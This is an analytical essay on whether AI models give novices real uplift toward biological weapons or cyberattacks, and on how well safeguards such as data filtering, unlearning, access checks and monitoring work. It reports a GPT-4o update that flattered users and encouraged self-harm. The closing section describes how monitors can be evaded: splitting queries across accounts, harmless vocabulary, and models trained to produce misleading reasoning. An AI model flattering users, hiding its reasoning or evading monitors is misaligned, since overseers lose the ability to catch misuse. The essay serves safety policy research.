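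These objections weaken the claim that organisational problems will always stop a biological programme, but they don't support the idea that written knowledge is enough. The Sverdlovsk facility had trained staff, equipment and decades of Soviet research behind it. The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 also suggest that experience matters. The FBI concluded that they were sent by one man, who had worked with anthrax for many years at an army laboratory. He died before a trial could test that conclusion. If the FBI was right, one experienced person did what Aum could not do with a staff and millions of dollars.

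## Whether AI can supply the practical skill that texts leave out

Unlike the description of the American bomb that Soviet physicists received from Klaus Fuchs, a language model can answer follow-up questions, interpret a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what to try next. This is closer to the help that the visitor from Moscow gave the laboratory in Glasgow. Premise 4 might therefore still hold for a model that can coach its user, even though written plans alone were not enough to build a nuclear weapon. Most of the evidence comes from biology, where researchers disagree about how much practical skill a harmful act needs and how much of that skill a model can teach.

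### The case for the barrier and the case against it

Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that practical skill remains a barrier. Delicate laboratory procedures depend on muscle memory and a trained sense of how things should look and feel, which people acquire by working beside someone experienced. This argument assumes that a biological weapon requires such skill, that text cannot convey it, and that models can offer only text. Past programmes such as Aum Shinrikyo's support the claim about weapons. The claim that models can offer only text is weaker than it used to be, because current models can also interpret images.

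Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, take the opposite view. Writing for RAND, an American research institute, they hold that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Their argument has four premises:

- People without formal training have completed complex technical work. The example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives in 2011.
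- Scientists have written down how to produce viruses, so text can convey more of this work than people assume.
- A model can describe in words most of what such a project needs in order to succeed, including how to acquire materials and carry out procedures.
- Models already do this accurately.

For the last premise, Brent and McKelvey talked to three 2024 models, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They judged that the models gave accurate guidance on producing live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and concluded that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons.

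The Norwegian case is weak support for a claim about biology because it involved chemistry, where Danzig thinks a trained person can follow a recipe. We also can't infer much from one success about how many others tried and failed. The dialogues are better evidence. They show whether the instructions were right, but a beginner might still be unable to follow them. The scientists in Vogel's account had the published instructions for the same virus and still failed. A model could add advice missing from those instructions if someone had written it down elsewhere, but only a laboratory test can show whether that advice would have been enough.

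Brent and McKelvey also object that current tests don't measure the help a model gives to people who are already skilled. This objection is strong because a trained biologist has the practical skill and may lack only some explicit knowledge. Premise 4 could therefore be true for that person even if it is false for every beginner.

Part of the disagreement comes from using the term "tacit knowledge" for very different skills. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. All three work at SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk.

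| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring small volumes of liquid | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a whole procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adjusting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a barrier for beginners, but they believe that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills and that many people have them. About 7,500 students compete each year in iGEM, a contest in engineering living organisms, and American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022. Most of those people had teachers, however, so the numbers are also consistent with Olvera's view that the skill comes from mentors.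 The estimates in the table rest on the authors' combined experience of about 60 years. Trials can measure how far a model can replace a teacher.

### Troubleshooting as a written test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it identifies all the true ones. Blind guessing would therefore succeed at most about one time in 16. Specialists who took the test for comparison had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI models and colleagues.

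*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model in the original study outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions within their own specialities. Newer models do better. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026), an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, compared with 21.6% for the experts, and scored about the same on a revised test with fewer shortcuts. However, it gained only about three percentage points over GPT-6 Astra and did worse on two other biology tests. The scores exclude questions the model refused, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, so they measure the model's knowledge rather than what an ordinary user can get from it.

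The results support part of the RAND argument. Laboratory staff typically explain in person why an experiment failed and seldom publish this advice, yet specialists were able to turn it into written questions that models can answer. In Collins's terms, much of this knowledge was missing from papers because of mismatched salience, where an expert doesn't realise that the reader needs it. But a written test can't include a skill that nobody can put into words. The model is also given a description of the problem, whereas a beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong and work out which details matter.

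*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in other biology tests no longer distinguish newer models from older ones. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much of this knowledge beginners can get from AI models. They gave people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments eight sets of problems that could be solved entirely on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as philosophy and English answered the written questions, each doing some tasks with models and others with only the web. Another 47, with technical backgrounds, worked on the programming and design problems, either with models throughout or with only the web. The models, which included o3, Gemini 2.5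 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were mostly from the first half of 2025.

Beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores for comparison, they also beat the experts, who had used only the web. Yet the models often scored higher alone than beginners did using them, so users were not getting everything the models could have told them. Few people took part, particularly for the written questions, but the effect was large enough that it is hard to doubt that even mid-2025 models helped greatly with this kind of work.

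### Beginners in a laboratory

The largest published trial of hands-on work found much less help. The research organisation Active Site ran it in Massachusetts from June to August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

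The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI along with the web, and 76 to use the web without AI tools. Apart from safety training and a four-hour introduction to using models, neither group received any instruction. For each task, participants received a goal and a list of available materials, some of them irrelevant, and had to work out the rest. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

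The five tasks used harmless materials but together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure liquids accurately, keep human cells growing, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. The main outcome was the share of participants who completed all three of the cell-growing, DNA assembly and virus production tasks.

| Outcome | With models | Web only |
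|---|---|---|
| Three main tasks: researchers' assumption before the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Three main tasks: prediction by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Three main tasks: actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells: actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells: people who attended regularly | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only four people with models and five without completed all three main tasks. Models seemed to help with growing cells, where people who had them succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was statistically significant only among regular attenders. People with models were also more likely to reach each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

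Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that a model would make a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that models hinder people. With so few completions, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is good evidence against an effect as large as the one Zhang and colleagues found on computer tasks, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

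More than half of the people without models kept cells growing to the required standard within eight weeks, with no teacher. Hong and colleagues had expected this to be hard because mentors usually teach sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells by eye. This result supports Jia and colleagues' claim that beginners can learn basic skills fairly quickly. The very low completion rate for the three main tasks supports Olvera, since people who managed one part of the work usually could not manage all of it.

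Real conditions could be harder or easier than the trial. The participants did not have to find materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. But they could work only during the sessions, and a more determined person might have learned to use the models better. Most of the skills in the trial are ordinary parts of biomedical training, so a developer who removed dangerous virology from a model would leave much of its advice on growing cells or assembling DNA intact, as expected from premise 1.

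Other hands-on studies have mostly been small or short. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees with no laboratory experience tried a standard exercise with bacteria, using either a reasoning model or only the web. The Active Site trial remains the main evidence on physical work, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still relies on it.

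### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, showed in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that participants in the Active Site trial lacked some of the knowledge of what to do, as well as the skill to do it. They reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with models. They looked closely at one decision in the DNA task, which pieces to join, because people can make it entirely on a computer.

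The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials as having requested the right ones. But many had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more chose the right pieces but the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the practical part of the task was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29), compared with the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count.

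Rodriguez and colleagues attribute many of the failures to wrong advice from the models, which is evidence against Brent and McKelvey's view as well as Olvera's. The trial used newer models than the three from 2024 that Brent and McKelvey judged good enough to guide a motivated user, and the newer models still made mistakes in a step that required no physical skill.

Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 did not finish, so a practical barrier remains. If all 60 people had started with the right plan and the same 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This is only an illustration, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. It suggests that accurate advice could have roughly doubled the number of people who succeeded at this task, but most would still have failed.

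Newer models give better advice than those used in the trial. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. That is likely, particularly for planning, but they infer it from what the models write rather than from what beginners achieve with them.

### What developers test

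Some of the risk reports that AI companies publish for new models, often called system cards, describe tests with people. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic ran such tests for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 in 2025. Beginners did noticeably better at the task of acquiring a biological weapon when they had help from the models, and this contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Earlier studies of this kind sometimes had only eight to ten participants, so the size of any effect was very uncertain. Both models are now several generations old.

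OpenAI's more recent system card, for GPT-6.2 Astra, includes several tests of the model without a human user. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes three of them. In one, the model read about experiments with unpublished results from seven academics and had to estimate whether each result would support a given hypothesis. In another, it had to propose new methods in computational biology. The third, by the company Sequitur Research, measured how much of a laboratory project the model could carry out in simulation, using three harmless organisms.

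Predicting an experiment's result is close to the judgement that biologists take years to acquire, so these tests may be more relevant to tacit knowledge than questions about facts. But no test of a model alone can measure uplift, and a simulation can't show what happens when a beginner contaminates a sample.

### Why software is different

In software security, the model can directly write the program that has to work. A user can run the program at once and give any error message back to the model, or let the model do all of this itself. The work doesn't require steady hands or a week's wait for a sample to grow. Security experts do have judgement that they never write down, such as a sense of which part of a program is worth examining, but a model can partly make up for lacking it by making many quick attempts.

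In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help, although nobody was defending it. Premise 4 is therefore close to true for many cyberattacks. An attacker on a real target still faces obstacles, such as defenders who may notice a failed attempt, but a lack of physical skill is not one of them.

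Better models also quickly improve people's results when the work is digital. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training AI models, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared only these two models, so it doesn't show how much either helped compared with no model.

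The same contrast appears within biology. SecureBio gave GPT-6.2 Astra scientific papers describing AI tools for biology and asked it to rebuild the tools. A version without biological safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, sometimes exceeding the published results. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that found scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. How much AI helps depends largely on whether the work is digital or physical, and a biological project usually includes both.

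### Images, video and automated laboratories

What counts as tacit knowledge can change, because a picture or a demonstration may convey well what words convey badly. Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology has already eroded parts of the tacit knowledge relevant to biological weapons. In the Active Site trial, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn sterile technique better by watching someone than by reading about it. YouTube videos would still be on the web even if a developer removed a capability from a model.

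Unlike a video, a model that can interpret photographs could comment on the user's own experiment. Early evidence that this helps is weak. About 60% of the participants with access to models in the Active Site trial uploaded images, but those who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. During the trial, participants with models also became less confident in them, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped. The trial used mid-2025 models, which may have been poor at judging photographs of cells.

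OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, tests that ability directly with 100 routine tasks based on raw laboratory data. Earlier tests mostly used pictures chosen for scientific papers, which tend to be clear. Everyday laboratory work also produces failed experiments, ambiguous images and contradictory observations. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these tasks but that models still fall short. Reliable performance on them would matter for premise 4, because recognising a common failure is one of the skills that take a beginner weeks or months to learn.

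Robots could remove the need for some manual skill. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 2025 model o4-mini wrote and ran instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which successfully assembled pieces of DNA. Newer models are probably better at this. The result resembles the earlier automation of the polymerase chain reaction, but it covers only one well-understood procedure. Somebody still has to obtain the robot, load it with the right materials and keep it working, and automation doesn't make living cells grow faster.

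Even a robot that handles equipment perfectly needs instructions about what to try after an experiment fails. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested this judgement with 20 decisions taken from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories. An AI agent received the records up to the decision and had to commit to the next step. The researchers checked each choice against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria.

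The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When Reilly and colleagues added a one-sentence hint, the agents' answers showed that they already had the relevant knowledge. The small models that could use Strassen's method but never reinvent it had a similar weakness. Each agent attempted each task only once, and a laboratory's decision is not always the only good one, so the scores may be somewhat too low. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and this kind of judgement may improve with further training. For now, a user who relies on a model and a robot would often need an experienced person to say what to do next.

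## What removal is worth as a safeguard

Removal seems to achieve little whether or not text from a model is enough to cause harm. If a lack of practical skill already stops most people who would misuse the model, removal changes little because they would fail even with the text. If text is enough, as it nearly is for many cyberattacks, removal would withhold what attackers need, but a competent model may rebuild what its developer took out.

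This dilemma is weaker than it looks, because most projects need both skill and text, and people differ in which they lack. The skilled users whom Brent and McKelvey worry about may lack only some facts. The dilemma also assumes that a model can rebuild any text that would be enough for someone to succeed, which is doubtful for facts that somebody had to measure.

Removal can therefore be a useful safeguard for knowledge that is explicit, hard to derive and hard to find elsewhere. Suppose the only record of the humidity above which a certain glue fails is a technician's note in an old factory newsletter. Nobody can deduce the figure from general chemistry, and hardly anyone would think to look in the newsletter, but a model trained on a scan of it may give the figure on request. A developer who leaves the newsletter out of the training data makes the figure obscure again. Some of the laboratory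 troubleshooting advice that models give may be of this kind, but standard textbook material is not, because anyone can look it up.

### One hundred would-be misusers

An example with invented numbers shows how much the value of removal depends on the subject. In it, 100 people want to use a model for some harmful project, and each person belongs in the first row that applies.

| | Mixed subject | Software | Rare measured facts |
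|---|---|---|---|
| Lack the practical skill | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| Have another source for the knowledge | 20 | 45 | 10 |
| Can get the model to derive the answer | 12 | 36 | 3 |
| Depend on what the developer removed | 8 | 9 | 27 |
| Last group as a share of those with the skill | 20% | 10% | 68% |

In the mixed subject, 60 of 100 people would fail even with the model's help. Half of the other 40 could get the answer from a textbook, a colleague or another model. The model can still work out the answer for 12 of the remaining 20, so removal affects 8 people. For software, most people have the skill, but the knowledge is easy to find or derive. Removal is most effective in the last column, where the model can seldom work out the answer and few people have another source.

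Progress in AI can raise or lower the number of people removal affects. If better coaching from models leaves only 40 people in the mixed subject without the skill, removal affects 12 people instead of 8, assuming the other proportions stay the same. If those models can also derive the answer for 90% of the people who have no other source, instead of 60%, removal affects only 3.

Removal may only delay even the 8, since some of them will eventually find a document or a specialist to help. If it did stop all 8, the number of capable misusers would fall from 40 to 32. If each has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one falls from 33% to 28%. That reduction is worthwhile if the disaster is bad enough and removal has few drawbacks, but nobody could rely on removal alone.

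### Open-weight and hosted models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can undo an update that turns out to be harmful. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A hosting company can also check who its customers are, screen their requests and close accounts, but none of these safeguards works once people have downloaded the weights.

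Removal therefore matters most for open-weight models, because their developers have few other safeguards, but users can also retrain these models. In the mixed subject, some of the 8 people might find suitable texts and use them to teach an open-weight model what it lacks. They usually can't retrain a hosted model, and the company hosting it also has a chance of catching the 12 who ask the model to derive the answer.

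Removal is also useful for hosted models, because their weights could be stolen. A thief would escape the company's monitoring but would still have a model without the removed knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody had publicly confirmed such a theft by December 2025, although AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

The protection one developer provides by removing a capability also depends on what other developers do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best models, depending on the capability. If a leading company filters its data and open-weight developers do not, someone seeking the dangerous knowledge may have to wait less than a year for an equally capable model that has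 it.

Some policy experts propose judging each open release by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. An unfiltered model has little marginal risk once a similar one is public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that many small additions can still make the total risk much larger. Judging releases by marginal risk can also discourage filtering, since a developer who filters alone prevents little while similar unfiltered models are available.

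### What developers filter and what experts advise

Most leading developers do some basic data filtering for safety, according to Rathi and Radford, who cite documents from OpenAI and Google DeepMind among others. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that model cards, the documents developers publish about their models, often omit how much data was filtered and how much computation the filtering took. Without those details, outsiders cannot judge how thorough the filtering was.

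OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, are the best-documented case. OpenAI trained versions of them to be as harmful as possible and reported that these versions did not reach its threshold for high capability. As of March 2026, no other leading open-weight developer was known to have published such a test before release. The result does not show that filtering worked, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites the same research as finding one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. The paper suggests that success may depend on the details.

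Expert reports are more favourable to filtering than to unlearning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates filtering as ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences that developers add later, but warns that filtering may harm useful capabilities. It also lists practical difficulties, including that web text is in many languages and that a passage may be harmful only in some contexts. It says unlearning can make models substantially safer, but that researchers have struggled to make it robust.

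The Singapore Consensus, from July 2026, describes careful filtering as "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release" and calls for developers to share filters for weapons-related content. Its more than 100 contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

These endorsements are not independent. The tenfold figure matches the experiments by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, and Casper is also a lead writer of the Singapore document. A separate comparison by Rathi and Radford suggests that the advantage of filtering over unlearning varies widely. Their largest model needed only 1.5 times as much text to relearn medicine after document filtering as after an unlearning method that scrambles representations, but 13 times as much after the strictest token filtering.

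### What removal costs

Honest users lose the most from removal, since medicine and computer defence draw on much of the same knowledge as attacks. It is still unclear whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without weakening defence. In the software column above, removal affects 9 of the 90 people with the skill to attack, while every defender who uses the model loses its help. If the attackers get what they need elsewhere, removal may leave the defenders worse off.

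A model that lacks knowledge of a subject may still answer questions about it, as one of Rathi and Radford's filtered models did when asked about botulism. The token-filtered models answered common health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model did.

Barez and colleagues point out that a model ignorant of security flaws may fail to recognise them. The same problem arises in other subjects. A kitchen assistant that has never read about food poisoning cannot warn a cook who leaves rice out overnight. Barez and colleagues also warn that removing knowledge of one chemical process could lead a model to suggest another that is just as harmful, and that combining several safety methods may damage a model more than any one of them does alone.

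Rathi and Radford tested part of this worry by training their filtered models to refuse health questions while still answering ordinary ones. After the same training, the model with the strictest token filtering refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it rarely refused ordinary questions. So a model can learn to refuse medical questions without medical knowledge.

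Document filtering did much worse, producing a model that refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. This is a concern because document filters like the one O'Brien and colleagues used are simpler to apply. Rathi and Radford think even the successful model learned only to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Their filtered models could separate medical text from other text but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. Such a model could learn to refuse a whole field, but would probably have trouble refusing only the dangerous questions in it. It might also miss the danger in a task that never names the subject.

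Lee and colleagues found that knowledge helps with this finer distinction. They trained 24 versions of a model to refuse hazardous biology questions, and varied how much correct hazardous knowledge each version learned. Versions that knew more were generally better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing ordinary virology questions, although the correlation was moderate (0.54).

### Marking knowledge instead of erasing it

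Lee and colleagues conclude that developers should keep hazardous knowledge in the model and control when the model uses it. Their method puts a special token before hazardous sentences in the training text. The model then learns to answer hazardous questions when the token is present and to refuse when it is absent. The company never adds the token when serving the public, so the model refuses by default. When users typed the token into a question themselves, the model refused slightly more often.

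On Qwen2.5-14B, this reduced accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 79.2% to 17.9%, while the average score on three sections of the academic test MMLU fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Other language models judged the written answers to questions without multiple-choice options.

| Version of the model | Hazardous questions refused | Hazardous questions answered with usable detail | Ordinary virology answered correctly | Ordinary virology refused |
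|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5% | 45.0% | 34.3% | 0% |
| Marking | 87.9% | 6.9% | 29.5% | 30.1% |
| Refusal training without marking | 94.7% | 3.5% | 21.7% | 48.2% |
| Unlearning by scrambling representations | 0.4% | 13.8% | 24.7% | 0% |

Marking preserved more correct virology answers than the other two methods, but the marked model still refused nearly a third of ordinary virology questions. The unlearned model almost never refused, and it usually answered hazardous questions incorrectly. Yet about one in seven of those responses contained detail that at least one judge considered usable, which a test that counts only correct answers would miss.

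Lee and colleagues make clear that marking suits only hosted models. The hazardous knowledge is still in the weights, so anyone who downloaded or stole them would have it. By choosing marking, a developer who plans to release the weights would give up the main advantage of filtering.

### Checking who is asking

A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may ask the same question, and no method that looks only at the text can tell them apart. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes that companies check the user as well. Experts would sort sensitive topics into categories by risk. Most content would stay open to everyone, moderately risky topics would require proof of identity, and the riskiest would require something like a biosafety certificate. When a classifier detected a restricted topic in the model's answer, the system would check the user's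 credentials.

This would also make it harder to split a dangerous question into several harmless-looking ones, because the system would restrict many of the smaller questions too. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. Basic identity checks cost under $2 per user.

The proposal is conceptual, and Wybitul reports no test of it. It would link people's names to their questions, and could exclude researchers in countries that do not issue the right certificates. It also assumes that people with credentials are safe, but the army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters would presumably have passed such a check.

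A company could also combine removal with user verification. Wybitul suggests confining each restricted subject to a separate module and letting the model use that module only for verified users. The reserved weights that Shilov and colleagues tested could serve as such a module if the company kept them instead of setting them to zero. A certified virologist could then still use knowledge that the public's model lacks. Nobody has shown that this works in a large model.

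Companies have already used a simpler safeguard for some hosted models by restricting access to the whole model. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the request of the US government, so that its capabilities could be assessed. OpenAI released it publicly on 9 July. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities. These restrictions also kept people without access from using the models for harmless work.

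### Unlearning a use instead of a subject

Some researchers hope to make a model lose the harmful uses of a concept and keep the harmless ones. To measure this, Kale and Harris (2026) built *ConceptGuard*, a set of 2,583 pairs of examples, each with a harmful and a harmless use of the same concept. The pairs cover 68 concepts, such as cybersecurity and disinformation. Kale and Harris taught four models both kinds of example, then applied four unlearning methods to the harmful ones. They scored the models' helpfulness on harmless requests minus their harmfulness on harmful ones.

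All the methods fell well short of a model that had learned only the harmless examples. In a typical case, gradient ascent on the smallest model reduced the overlap between the model's text and the harmful examples from 0.63 to 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1, but it also reduced the overlap with the harmless examples from 0.67 to 0.18. Results depended more on the concept and the model than on the method. The harmful examples came from an older language model, GPT-3.5, so they may be easier to recognise than real expert material.

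Ronchetti used the same pairs to test the method that changes weights only in directions that harmless questions do not use, and got better results on one small model, Qwen3.5-4B. In a further test, the share of harmful requests the model complied with fell from 17.9% to 1.5%. When the context also contained a scientific example, the share fell from 37.4% to 15.8%, so adding the example still raised compliance substantially after the weights were changed. The model did not recover the capability during 100 steps of further training, but O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models with far more training.

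None of these results shows that a model can keep the supporting facts but be unable to combine them. A model may refuse a request with an obviously harmful purpose and still answer harmless questions whose answers a user could piece together into the same information.

### Whether rebuilding is easier to notice

Defenders of removal reply that a model writes much more when it derives an answer than when it recalls one, so even successful rebuilding is easier to notice.

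Removal can turn a weak monitor into a fairly good one, because the model has to derive an answer it could otherwise have remembered. If a monitor has a 10% chance of flagging any one suspicious passage, it has only a 10% chance of catching a remembered answer that fits in a single passage. If the model needs 15 such passages to derive the answer, and the chances are independent, the monitor has a 79% chance of flagging at least one of them.

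But the chances may be far from independent. A monitor that misses the first passage because it uses harmless vocabulary may miss all 15 for the same reason. Users can also spread their questions over several conversations or accounts, so that no monitor receives the whole derivation. If a user supplies the missing document, the model has little left to derive, although a company can at least screen the document.

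The reply also depends on models continuing to write out their reasoning honestly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reading a model's reasoning is an effective but sometimes unreliable way to find flaws in it, and models trained to produce harmless-looking reasoning can learn to mislead. Newer models can also combine more facts without writing out the steps than older ones can. If that trend continues, a model may be able to complete a short derivation without writing any of it down.

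False alarms limit what a company can do with the warnings. Wybitul estimates that about 8,500 of every million queries concern pathogens. If one of those is an attempt at misuse and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the others, staff will have to review about 85 harmless conversations to find it. Students and researchers also ask models to reason through unfamiliar biology, and their conversations may look much like an attempt to rebuild a removed capability.

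The monitor may also miss a dangerous conclusion if it has the same gaps in knowledge as the model it checks. Wybitul notes that companies sometimes use monitors less capable than the main model to avoid slowing down its answers, and that attackers can exploit this difference in capability. A company could use an unfiltered model to monitor the filtered one, but it would then have to train a model with the dangerous knowledge and secure its weights.
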